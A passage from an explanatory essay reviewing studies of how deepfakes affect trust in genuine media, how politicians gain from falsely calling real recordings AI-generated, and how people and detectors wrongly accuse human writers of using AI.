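Detection tests measure how suspicious people are, but not whether fakes caused the suspicion. To test that, researchers have to show a fake to some people and not others, then compare how the two groups respond to genuine material. Few have done this. In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) searched for peer-reviewed research up to April 2024 on how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour, and found 22 studies. Only two dealt with beliefs about authentic information, and none of the 22 checked whether effects lasted.

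The earlier of the two studies, a British experiment from 2020, used a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. The researchers split 2,005 people into three groups. Two saw short clips that included the insult. The third saw the whole video, in which the comedian Jordan Peele reveals that he is doing the voice. The researchers asked everyone whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

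About 15% of those who saw the four-second clip and 16% of those who saw the 26-second clip said yes, compared with 17% of those who saw the reveal, so the shorter clips were no more deceptive. But 35% and 37% of those who saw the shorter clips said they didn't know, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the reveal. People who said they didn't know also reported less trust in news on social media.

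The effect on trust was tiny. The researchers estimated that the uncertainty caused by the short clips lowered trust by 0.015 points on a four-point scale, equivalent to one or two people in every hundred moving down a point. They found no other effect on trust. Every group saw a deepfake, so we can't tell whether the short clips lowered trust or Peele's explanation raised it. The experiment is better evidence that a fake can leave people unsure about its own content than that it makes them doubt other things.

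In the second study that Ching and colleagues describe, participants rated a news item as real or fake twice, and some saw a deepfake of a public figure in between. This design is better for measuring the deepfake's effect because it compares each person's judgement of the same item before and after the deepfake. The deepfake affected how people judged real information about the public figure.

Later experiments looked at what happens when people know they have seen a fake. In *After Deception*, Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024) showed 951 Germans either a deepfake or a genuine item, as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. People shown a deepfake found media in general less credible once they were told it was fake, whatever its format. People shown a genuine item didn't change their view of the media, but they too lost confidence in their ability to tell real from fake, which suggests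 that people can lose this confidence without being fooled.

In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) told people from the start which videos were AI-generated. People who first watched the AI-generated videos doubted the genuine videos that followed more, and were less confident in their judgements, than people who had watched only genuine ones. They also felt less socially connected. Since nobody had tried to deceive them, this is fairly direct evidence of harm through audience reaction. However, the study had 100 participants, so an even split would put only 50 in each group, and the result needs repeating. Every video in the second part was also genuine, so the study couldn't test whether the same people would have caught more fakes.

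Some results suggest no effect, or the opposite one. In *False failures, real distrust* (Ahmed, Masood and colleagues, 2025), a deepfake of a bridge collapsing increased distrust of the government among Americans but not among Singaporeans. That finding concerns trust in government, not trust in genuine recordings, and some of the Americans may have believed the collapse was real. Times Higher Education's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe it* (2025), a page sponsored by the university that ran the research, describes a study of 8,070 people in several countries in which those who came across the same fake video of Kim Kardashian again were more likely to believe it. If exposure only taught people to doubt, we would expect them to be less likely to believe it.

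The experiments that did find doubt mostly asked people how credible, doubtful or trustworthy they found things. To estimate the total harm, we would need to know how many genuine clips viewers go on to reject. We can't infer that from those answers, because someone can feel less sure about videos in general and still believe the next one she sees.

### When trust falls but readership rises

In one large field experiment, readers' attitudes and behaviour moved in opposite directions. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 of its readers took a short picture quiz. Half had to pick out the AI-generated picture in each of three pairs. The others saw real pictures and had to name the countries the pictures came from.

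Readers who took the AI quiz got 28% of the answers right, compared with 88% for the geography quiz. Afterwards they were considerably more worried about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. Their trust in news outlets and social media platforms fell by 0.05 standard deviations, though Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) gave the fall as 0.1 in an earlier version of the paper. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by 0.019 points on a scale that goes up to 3, which is equivalent to two readers in every hundred moving down a step.

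Yet the same readers' visits to the newspaper's website rose by about 2.5% relative to the other group's over the next three days, before the effect faded. After five months, about 3% of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4% of the other group.

Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes every source less reliable, but a good newspaper loses less reliability because it can check its material. Readers trust it a little less but need it more, because other sources have become worse. Similarly, people who learn that their tap water is unsafe may become slightly suspicious of bottled water, but they will buy more of it.

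The result shows that a fall in trust isn't necessarily harmful. A survey of these readers would have found that a reminder about fakes had damaged their trust in an honest newspaper, but their browsing suggests that many responded sensibly by going to a source that checks its pictures.

However, about 94% of the participants were subscribers, who already had a newspaper they trusted. The result may not apply to people without a trusted source, such as the Iranians who distrusted both their own government's death toll and Israel's evacuation warnings. The quiz also only reminded readers that fakes exist, which is different from discovering one in the news. One of the researchers works for the newspaper, and the finding that worry about AI sells subscriptions suits its interests, although the team also published the fall in trust.

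The effect on attitudes may also be short-lived. When the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026, they found no effect on worry or trust. But these people gave the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* an average trust rating of 2.997 out of 3, so there was almost no variation in trust to explain. The same team ran a larger experiment in September and October 2025, planned for about 150,000 subscribers. According to its registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), some readers received an article and quiz about deepfake videos. The registered outcomes are visits and subscriptions, so the experiment should provide more evidence about readers' behavior than about their trust.

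### Whether people doubt as much as the formula predicts

The formula describes a voter who knows how many fakes there are and adjusts her beliefs accordingly. Darapaneni and colleagues admit that most voters probably don't do this. They think the bigger danger is that people who want to reject a genuine recording now have an excuse.

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, found that people hardly adjusted their impressions of an email's sender for the possibility that AI had written it. They asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email, for instance from a colleague or someone close to them, and then rate the sender. They told some participants that the sender had written it, some that AI had, and some that it could be either. They told the rest nothing about AI.

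A reader who isn't sure whether a person or AI wrote an email should rate the sender somewhere between the ratings she would give in each case. If she would give 6 points for writing the email and 4 for using AI, and thinks the two are equally likely, she should give 5. But participants who heard nothing about AI rated the sender almost exactly as if a person had written every word. Even those who learned that AI might be involved rated the sender too generously. Participants made this error even though 46% of them had used an AI tool to write a message in the previous two weeks.

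If people treated recordings the same way, fakes would do much less damage to trust than the formula suggests, and ordinary deception would be the bigger problem. But people may be more suspicious of a recording of a politician asking for a bribe than of an email from a colleague. Nobody in these scenarios had an obvious reason to fake anything, and the participants hadn't just seen a fake from the same sender. Whether people have fakes in mind also seems to matter a good deal. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), an eye-tracking study, suggests that people watch videos differently as soon as they know that some could be fake.

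Trust also depends on the setting. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in online book reviews, describes earlier research on the "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written material less when they believe it is mixed with human work. Lena began to see her feed as that kind of mixture the day she saw the video of Marsh.

There is also some evidence that people overestimate the problem. *Echoes of Doubt* cites research finding that people come across misinformation less often than is commonly assumed, although public concern about it is fairly high. But people can worry a lot about something they think is rare, so their concern doesn't show that they overestimate the share of fakes. To test that, researchers would have to ask people to estimate the share and compare their answers with a count of what they had actually seen.

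Sudan is the closest real example of people doubting genuine content when AI fakes are uncommon. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* found that AI-generated disinformation was still limited in Sudanese feeds, where most false material was text or real footage taken out of context. Sudanese users still dismissed some genuine material as AI-generated, apparently because it didn't suit their political views.

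This kind of doubt is selective. Pike's supporters may dismiss the recording of him as fake but readily believe a recording of his opponent, and a denial from Pike could help them do it. In an online experiment by Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), politicians who falsely claimed that a video was a deepfake came across as better leaders than those who apologised. A survey of how much Pike's supporters trust recordings in general might show no change, even if all of them had rejected the recording of him.

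## False claims that real evidence is AI-generated

When the recording of Pike came out, he called it an AI fake, like the one of Marsh. He could have kept quiet, apologised, or simply denied ever asking anyone for a bribe.

In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron argued that deepfakes help guilty people escape blame for what they really said or did, because they can claim that real evidence is fake. Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for this benefit. A footnote in the paper quotes the journalist Franklin Foer, who predicted that a culprit caught on camera "will simply declare the visual evidence a malicious concoction".

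Darapaneni and colleagues measure the liar's dividend as how much listeners should doubt a recording. If they should be 88% sure that an unsigned recording is genuine, Pike's dividend is the remaining 12%. But a politician can gain even if nobody doubts the recording, for instance because his supporters like to see him fight back. Experiments therefore usually ask people both whether they support the politician and whether they believe the evidence.

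### Creating uncertainty and rallying supporters

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes two strategies politicians use when they falsely call a story fake. The first is to make people unsure what is true. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and that people should be patient. He didn't have to show that any particular image was fake. Pike could likewise say that nobody can be sure of a recording now that AI can copy voices. Some voters would suspend judgement, and he would keep votes he would have lost if they had been sure the recording was real.

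The other strategy is to blame an enemy. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, was taped making derogatory comments about women and Black people. Experts had confirmed that the tapes were authentic, but he called them "phony, engineered tapes" and said that his opponents were using them to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. Pike could say that Marsh's friends faked his voice to get revenge. His supporters would then have a reason to stand by him even if they privately recognised his voice, because the argument would be about whose side they were on.

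A voter who knows the recording is genuine may still back Pike out of loyalty. Pike hasn't deceived that voter, but he keeps the vote, just as he does with voters who believe his claim that the recording is AI-generated.

### Five experiments in the United States

Schiff and colleagues tested both strategies in five survey experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, with 15,287 American adults in total. They used real stories about four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, who had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. One was Todd Akin, whose remarks both parties had condemned. Some participants watched a video of the remarks and others read a transcript.

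In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw one the researchers had written. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), the researchers' summary for the Brookings Institution, quotes a line from the uncertainty version: "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there." The rallying version blamed the politician's opponents.

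Every participant then rated how much they agreed that they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The researchers combined the four answers into one score and reported changes in standard deviations. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone from the median to above about 58% of people.

The table shows the gains over silence in Studies 1 and 4, which had the same design and tested both text and video.

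| Scandal and response | Study 1, February 2021 | Study 4, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, creating uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Text, rallying supporters | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Video, creating uncertainty | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Video, rallying supporters | No significant gain | 0.14 |

When a scandal is reported in text, the politician gains a fairly large amount of support for a single short statement. In Study 1, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. In Study 4, the false claim reduced this share from 58% to about 49%.

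Both strategies worked on independents, the politician's own party and the opposing party, although the researchers had expected uncertainty to work best on independents and rallying to work best on the politician's own party. Rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's party and by 0.17 among people from the opposing party. However, the opposing party's supporters moved, on average, only from strongly disagreeing that they would support the politician to disagreeing. That may soften criticism of him, but it is unlikely to win him many votes.

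### Why the claims worked better against text

Video is harder to explain away than a transcript because people tend to trust what they can see and hear. The participants may also have known too little about deepfakes to find the excuse plausible. In Study 1, 22% had never heard of software that produces fake videos, compared with 8% in Study 4, the only study in which a claim worked against video. But Study 4 also took place just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger, and recruited people through a different survey company. Any of these differences could explain why the result changed.

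The politicians called the videos deepfakes but said only that the written stories were false and misleading. The strongest evidence for a liar's dividend therefore comes from people who read a claim that didn't mention AI.

Study 3, which used only text, suggests that the politicians could have done about as well with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. The uncertainty claim raised support by 0.10 standard deviations compared with an apology and by 0.06 compared with a plain denial, but the second difference could easily be due to chance.

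### Belief, fact-checks and trust in the media

If these claims work by deceiving people, they should reduce belief in the scandal. Studies 1, 2 and 4 found no significant change in belief, but their questions were ambiguous. Someone who agreed that "the story" was true might have meant the scandal or the politician's claim about it. In Study 5, the question quoted the remark, and participants said whether the politician had really made it. Of those who saw no response from him, 44% thought he had, compared with 36% after the uncertainty claim and 35% after the rallying claim. So deception probably accounts for some of the gain, at least for text, though it is hard to say how much.

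A fact-check might undo the damage. In Study 2, the gain in support disappeared among participants who read a statement rejecting the politician's claim. This is encouraging, but the claim had raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations in that test, which was barely distinguishable from zero, so we don't know whether a fact-check would cancel a gain of 0.2.

The claims didn't reduce trust in the media compared with silence. In Study 3, trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the uncertainty claim than after the apology, but it was also 0.09 lower after a plain denial. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the apology may have raised trust, since a politician who apologises confirms that the journalists were right. If so, false denials keep the media from gaining trust they had earned, rather than making people more cynical than before.

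The conditions in these experiments were also unusually good for a liar. Participants saw the response straight after the scandal, and except in the fact-checking test, no journalist or opponent contradicted it. But the politicians had left office and had few devoted supporters to rally, and offensive remarks are less serious than bribery. We can't tell from these experiments whether Pike would do better or worse than the politicians in them.

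### A German experiment with genuine videos

A newer experiment found a much larger gain, this time against video. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring their words, either Dade Phelan of Texas or Robin Comey of Connecticut. The researchers told participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an invented apology or an invented claim that the clip was a deepfake, and rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7.

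Phelan scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology. Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01, respectively. Overall, scores were 1.22 points higher after the deepfake claim than after the apology, a difference of nearly one standard deviation. This difference is about ten times the one Schiff and colleagues found for text.

Neither politician in this experiment stayed silent, so we can't tell how much the lie helped and how much the apology hurt. If a politician who said nothing would have scored 4.2, the deepfake claim raised the rating by almost nothing and the apology lowered it by more than a point. If a silent politician would have scored 3, the lie accounts for the whole difference between the two politicians' ratings. A politician who apologizes for being drunk at work also admits to the kind of failing that a leadership rating measures.

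Grohmann and colleagues used an apology as the comparison because it was the usual response to video evidence before deepfakes, when a denial would have looked absurd. This is a reasonable comparison for a politician deciding between lying and confessing, but many would rather say nothing.

The claim made people doubt the videos. On a scale from 1 (genuine) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided, Phelan's clip scored 5.21 after the deepfake claim and 4.09 after the apology. So people were undecided even after reading that Phelan had admitted the clip was real. They may already have been suspicious, or the questionnaire may have made them suspicious by defining deepfakes just before asking.

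Yet the researchers estimated that only 0.20 points of the politicians' 1.22-point advantage, about a sixth, came from people thinking the video was manipulated. The rest may reflect respect for a politician who stands firm or contempt for one who confesses. If so, a test that measured only whether viewers believed the lie would miss most of the politician's gain from it.

The estimate is rough because the researchers measured doubt with a single question, and an imprecise measure can understate the contribution of doubt. People may also have decided that they liked the politician first and then given him the benefit of the doubt. The sample was mostly German students, with an average age of about 30, and none of the participants could vote for Phelan or Comey. Unlike the people in Pike's town, these students had no side to take when judging a stranger from Texas.

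As in most of the American comparisons, the false claim had no significant effect on trust in the media. People who thought the video was manipulated tended to trust the media less, but their distrust may have come first.

### When somebody else calls the recording fake

People who don't appear in a genuine recording may also call it fake. During the Russian invasion of Ukraine, some supporters of Ukraine dismissed a genuine video of Vladimir Putin, calling him a hologram because his hand seemed to glitch as it moved towards a microphone. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) tested the effects of such accusations in the Netherlands by showing people an authentic political video about the European Union's Green Deal, a package of climate policies. Some participants also saw a bogus fact-check, which said either that the video contained misinformation or that it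 was a deepfake. They saw it either straight after the video or three days later.

Both accusations made the video less credible, even when they came late, and the effect lasted three days. Neither accusation changed people's views on the policies in the video. Similarly, a listener could become less sure about the recording of Pike and still vote against him, perhaps because she never liked him.

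Participants also found the deepfake accusation less credible than the milder accusation of misinformation, which is evidence against the idea that AI gives liars their best excuse. At the time, writing a false fact-check was much easier than making a convincing fake video, so participants had good reason to suspect the fact-check. Video generators have since become far better and cheaper, so the deepfake accusation may be more believable now.

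A false claim that evidence is AI-generated can help a party that didn't make the claim. Some accounts called the photograph of the children's graves in Minab AI-generated, and anyone who believed them had less reason to ask who had bombed the school, which helped the United States.

The Iranian government's record probably made the accusation easier to believe. Alimardani and Rigot point out that the government had long dismissed evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication, and now other people were dismissing its evidence in the same way. They argue that the burden of proof fell on the victims' families, who had to show that the deaths and their own grief were real. This harm doesn't depend on how many people believed the accusation, which no one seems to have measured, because even if a verified photograph disproves it, the parents will still have read that their children's graves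 were fake.

### A denial that failed in Sudan

In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol tried to explain away a leaked recording in which he and two other political figures expressed controversial views about the 2018 revolution and prominent political leaders. He posted a "Joint Public Statement" with one of the other two, saying that their enemies had made the recording with AI. He argued that samples of their voices were easy to find and that anyone could now imitate a voice, even a dead person's. Investigations later found that the recording was authentic.

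*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* examined 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's post on X. Only two (1.9%) accepted his false claim of a deepfake, while 91.4% rejected it. By comparison, ten of 106 comments (9.4%) trusted an actual deepfake, the AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief that the presenter Jonny Gould had shared.

Many of the commenters who rejected Ardol's story based their arguments on the recording itself, which contained inside jokes and local slang. One pointed out that three people were talking, that a GPS device was audible in the background, and that two of the voices overlapped in a way that AI couldn't yet produce. Others relied on what they knew of Ardol. Some told him to stand by his words, and one said that nobody would bother to fake him because "you're nothing".

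The comparison has several limitations. Commenters don't represent everyone who saw a post, and they may be more political than the rest. The sample covered only one platform and left out comments containing profanity, which probably removed some of Ardol's angriest critics. Nobody asked the commenters whether they thought the recordings were real, so their beliefs had to be inferred from what they wrote.

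Commenters also counted as distrusting if they thought Gould's recording was genuine but rejected his description of it, which was a common response. So the deepfake probably deceived more than 9.4% of the commenters. We also can't infer from two posts by different people, eight months apart, how often false denials work in Sudan, let alone elsewhere.

The American experiments could be consistent with Ardol's experience, although they found that even opponents softened after a false claim. An opponent who moves from strongly disagreeing to disagreeing might still post an insult. Ardol's critics also knew him and could compare the recording with his past conduct, whereas most participants in the experiments had only a short story and a brief reply to judge by.

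### Leaders whose supporters and enemies disagree about whether they are alive

A different false claim had much more success in Sudan. Early in the war that began in April 2023, supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti, the leader of the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that every later video of him was fake. Some said AI had generated the videos, while others suggested they showed a twin or a humanoid robot. Well-known politicians repeated the story, although detection tools indicated it was wrong.

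Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, surveyed people about the rumour. Of 378 who had seen a video of Hemedti after his supposed death, 52.6% believed it was real. The other 47.4% distrusted it or weren't sure. The survey doesn't show how many of the doubters thought the video was AI-generated, but it suggests that a false claim that a video is fake can persuade or confuse a large share of an audience.

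*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* attributes much of the difference to what people wanted to be true. Some people thought Hemedti deserved to die, and others hoped his death would end the war. Few commenters had a similar reason to want Ardol to be innocent. The rumour about Hemedti also lasted longer and was spread by many people, whereas Ardol's statement came from two politicians trying to save their reputations.

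Doubts about whether a leader is alive or well can have serious consequences. According to Schiff and colleagues, an allegation that a video of Gabon's president looking healthy was a deepfake helped spur an unsuccessful military coup. *Liar's dividend*, an encyclopedia article, lists a *New York Times* report from March 2026 about a "proof of life" video that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted amid doubts caused by AI. Another video can't easily settle such doubts, because people who rejected the first one can reject the second for the same reason. Meeting people in public would be more convincing, but a wartime leader may have good reasons to avoid it.

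### Macron's remarks about the October 2026 riots

Some claims about AI fakes are too vague to call true or false. On 17 October 2026, protests over living costs in France turned into rioting and looting. Donald Trump blamed immigrants, and Netanyahu said France had surrendered to an invasion by Islamic extremists. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, responded in Doha four days later, according to AFP's Japanese-language report *Macron condemns foreign leaders who use French riots for their own election campaigns* (2026). He said foreign leaders were campaigning at France's expense, and he condemned the comments many people had made in response to misinformation, including AI-generated fake videos.

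Macron named no particular images, and ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026) notes that he didn't explain how he knew they were false. He was probably right that some fakes were circulating. Popular AI's blog post *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (2026) cites reports by *Le Monde* and the German broadcaster ZDF about synthetic images of the protests, including one that apparently showed a demonstrator dressed as the Pink Panther. But a great deal of genuine footage of violence was circulating too.

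Macron didn't deny that the riots had happened or call a genuine recording fake, so this isn't a clear case of the liar's dividend. But people may apply his words to whatever footage they dislike. Someone who wants to believe that the police behaved well can decide that a real video of police violence was one of the fakes he meant. Macron gave no examples that anyone could check to correct that mistake. If he had named the Pink Panther picture, he could have made the same complaint about Trump without casting doubt on anything else.

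### Denials that gain time

A false claim that evidence is fake can help the person who makes it even if the people judging the evidence don't believe it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers evidence before the International Criminal Court, such as a video in which a commander gives an unlawful order. The commander might say that somebody cloned his voice. Even if the judges don't believe him, they may still need to hear from experts, which takes time and money, and they might give the video less weight than it deserves. His supporters outside the court can also repeat that the evidence is in dispute.

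Defendants in ordinary courts can also claim that real evidence is AI-generated. Prosecutors accused Guy Reffitt of bringing a handgun to the US Capitol during the riot of 6 January 2021, and according to the encyclopedia article, his lawyer argued that evidence against him might be AI-generated. A jury convicted him in 2022. But a prosecutor with plenty of evidence can overcome such an argument more easily than a human rights group with one video from a witness who has since fled or died.

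Delay also matters outside court. If the council votes on Pike's contract in a week and an audio expert needs three weeks, his denial only has to remain plausible until the vote. An experiment that measures support immediately after a denial would capture some of this benefit, but one that waited for the expert's report might find no effect, even though Pike had already got what he wanted.

### What AI adds to ordinary denial

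People denied true accusations long before AI. Dastis and Fouts both made their claims in 2017, when few people had heard of deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues found that a plain denial worked about as well as a claim of misinformation, and they accept that today's liars may gain no more than earlier ones did. Plain denials may also work better than they used to because people now think of the AI excuse themselves, as a voter might on hearing Pike say "That isn't me."

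AI should matter most for recordings, because it gives people a plausible reason to reject them. Suppose that of 100 incriminating recordings of politicians, 98 are genuine and two are fake. Both innocent politicians and half of the guilty ones say the recordings are fake, so voters hear 51 denials, of which only two, or about 4%, are true. Then AI makes forgery easy, and 20 of every 100 recordings are fake. If everyone behaves as before, voters hear 20 true denials and 40 false ones, so a third are true. Voters who used to dismiss such denials automatically would now be wrong to do so.

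The excuse may stop working if too many people use it. If all 80 guilty politicians call their recordings fake, only 20 out of 100 denials are true. That hurts Marsh as well as Pike, because voters hear the same denial from both of them, even though hers is true. Schiff and colleagues note in discussing their results on video that if people don't believe a politician who calls a genuine video a deepfake, they may not believe one who correctly identifies a deepfake either. Grohmann and colleagues suggest testing whether repeated false claims eventually turn people against the liar.

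The experiments don't yet show how much AI has added to the liar's dividend. The best evidence for the dividend comes from written stories, where AI adds least because anyone could always make up a quotation. For video, the main evidence is two American tests that found little effect and a German test that found a large one but compared the lie only with an apology. None of the three tested audio alone, although Fouts, Ardol and Pike all had to explain away recordings of their voices. False claims of AI may work best against audio, because voice cloning is now cheap and listeners can't check the speaker's lips or hands.

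Researchers could play people a genuine recording like the one of Pike and randomly assign them to one of four responses from the person recorded: silence, an apology, a plain denial, or a claim that AI faked it. Comparing the last two would show what mentioning AI adds. Repeating the experiment every year would show whether the excuse becomes more or less effective as fakes become more common.

Even a large effect would be hard for an AI developer to prevent, because Pike can make his denial without using a model. He only needs voters to know that AI models can make fake videos, and they have already learned that from the fake video of Marsh.

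## Real people and real work mistaken for AI

Pike calls a genuine recording fake because it helps him, but people can make the same charge against someone who has nothing to hide. Suppose Dina writes a long, tidy post on the town forum about the council's accounts, and a neighbour who has read about the bots replies, "Nice try, ChatGPT." Dina now has to show that she wrote the post herself, and she has no obvious way to do it.

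### The survivor of the Bondi Beach attack

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney, killing 15 people. A bullet grazed the head of Arsen Ostrovsky, an Israeli lawyer, who posted a selfie showing himself covered in blood and gave interviews on the beach wearing a bandage. An AI-generated image soon circulated of a man who looked like him smiling while a make-up artist applied fake blood. It got more than 41,000 likes on X, according to Full Fact's *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online* (2025). Many captions called him a "crisis actor", meaning someone paid to feign an injury, and said the attack was staged.

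1News' *'Millimetres from death'* (2025) reports that Ostrovsky still had bullet fragments in his head when he first saw the fakes. He wrote on X that he had seen them while hospital staff were preparing him for surgery, and that he would "not dignify this sick campaign of lies and hate with a response", though even saying this meant posting about them. A second fake followed within days. Matthew Elmas's *Wounded Bondi survivor again being targeted with AI-generated images* (2025) reports that someone had removed his bandage from a photograph shared by the Israeli embassy in Australia.

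The first image was fairly easy to identify as AI-generated. It carried an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their pictures, the writing on the man's shirt was gibberish, and his ear was the wrong shape. But Grok, the chatbot built into X, described it to users as consistent with a real photo, and Gizmodo reported that ChatGPT also described it as not AI. One user shared a detection website's result that gave a 0% probability of AI. These errors let a fake pass as real and also gave people a reason to doubt a real man, since his wound had to be fake if the picture was genuine.

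Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that the replies included antisemitic abuse, threats, and accusations that he had staged the incident. Of the 112 suspected AI fakes they examined, they thought only this one could have directly triggered abuse of one person serious enough to damage that person's health. They found no evidence that it had done so.

Much of this harm worked through deception, since some people evidently took the picture as proof, but the replies don't show how many of the abusers believed it. Some of those who sent antisemitic insults to a man with a head wound may have welcomed the excuse without looking at the ear.

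### Two prize-winning stories

Ostrovsky had doctors, witnesses and television footage to support him. A short story has no such evidence, so readers who doubt its author tend to turn to software.

The Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the £10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing on 6 October 2026. CNN's *'An impossible argument to win'* (2026) reports that five days later *The Atlantic* published an article suggesting that AI had written his story. Pangram, a commercial detector, had flagged almost all of the story as AI-generated. The prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, complained in BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026) that she heard about the allegation on a Friday and the article came out that Sunday.

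The prize's investigators then spent a month on the case. They interviewed Kundizeza, compared his drafts, and calculated from the timestamps that he had spent 27 hours on the story. They cleared him in November. He told NPR, in *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), that he had feared for his career and that some people still trusted the Pangram score over the investigation. He also said that anyone who disputes a detector's result gets dismissed as "anti-tech".

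*The Atlantic* replied that Pangram had classified all 25 previous winners as entirely human, and that it was therefore in the public interest to raise the possibility that Pangram was right about this one. The comparison does show that Pangram doesn't routinely flag the kind of fiction that wins this prize. But Pangram's result is based only on how the story reads. If the magazine had waited a month, it could also have reported on the drafts, which are evidence of how the story was written.

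Jamir Nazir of Trinidad had a similar experience a few months earlier. After he won the Caribbean section of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, readers pointed to phrases that they thought sounded like AI, and many shared results from AI detectors. The prize's organisers examined drafts, notes and timestamped documents and concluded that AI had played no part in the winning stories. Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reports that he went on to win the overall prize from 7,806 entries. The literary magazine *Granta*, which had published the regional winners since 2012, still ended the arrangement, so future winners will lose the chance to be published there even though nobody has accused them of using AI.

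In a third case, the organisers of France's Goncourt prize investigated Thélyson Orélien's first novel for AI use and dropped it from their longlist. He denies using AI, and without the organisers' evidence we can't tell whether the accusation was wrong.

### How often detectors flag human writing

The best detectors now rarely mistake text that a person wrote without help for AI writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on 9,687 human texts in English. Pangram 4.1 flagged none, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but other tests had similar results. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts.

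Other tools are much worse. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2025 audit in which freely available detectors mistook up to 78% of human text for AI. A detector's flag is therefore weak evidence if the accuser doesn't say which detector was used.

Suppose a school runs a detector on 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI. If the detector catches 90% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones, it flags 90 AI essays and 45 human ones, so a third of the flagged students wrote their own work. A teacher who hears that the detector is "95% accurate on human writing" could easily assume that only one in 20 flagged students is innocent.

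If the school used a detector that wrongly flagged only one human essay in 5,000, it could expect to flag 0.18 honest students instead of 45. But across nine million human-written essays, the same detector would still flag 1,800 honest students. A journalist who used it to check 10,000 human-written stories would expect two false alarms, and readers would probably hear about only those two.

These error rates also leave out people who write their own work and then ask AI to tidy it up. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested this on scientific abstracts. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After AI lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Pangram flagged 80% of recent abstracts with light edits, and GPTZero flagged 49%.

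In the school example, suppose that 200 of the 900 honest students had AI correct their grammar. At a rate of 64%, the detector would flag 128 of them, more than the 90 it flags for AI-written essays. Whether those 128 did anything wrong depends on the school's rules. Students who do cheat can disguise AI text. When the researchers ran AI rewrites through a tool that makes text sound more human, both detectors missed more than 96% of the rewrites.

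The risk of a false accusation also depends on how the accuser reads a detector's result. GPTZero can label a text "AI", "mixed" or "human" and give a confidence level. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested it on university application essays from before ChatGPT. The share of essays wrongly flagged was very low when only the "AI" label counted, but about ten times higher when "mixed" labels and less confident results counted too.

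### Judging by eye

Many accusers don't use software. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, found that on average people tell AI content from human content no better than chance, and that they do worse with text than with images or voices. In a 2025 Japanese survey that *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites, participants recognised human text as human only 31.5% of the time. They were far more suspicious than the people in the image tests, who tended to accept what they saw. The rate of false accusation therefore depends a lot on the material and how researchers ask the question.

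People can also agree about which text sounds human without being right. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), 251 judges compared pairs of documents and picked the one that seemed more human. They slightly favoured writers who had been warned about AI detection, but their choices didn't match how much the writers had used AI. However, *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research in which people who used language models for writing every day identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the passages that gave it away.

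In the same study's sample of 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers, 4.4% alleged that AI had written the book. For books about generative AI, the share was 35.1%. Some reviewers had good evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Others apparently used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Besides the usual criticism, a human author who writes a dull book may now be accused of not having written it.

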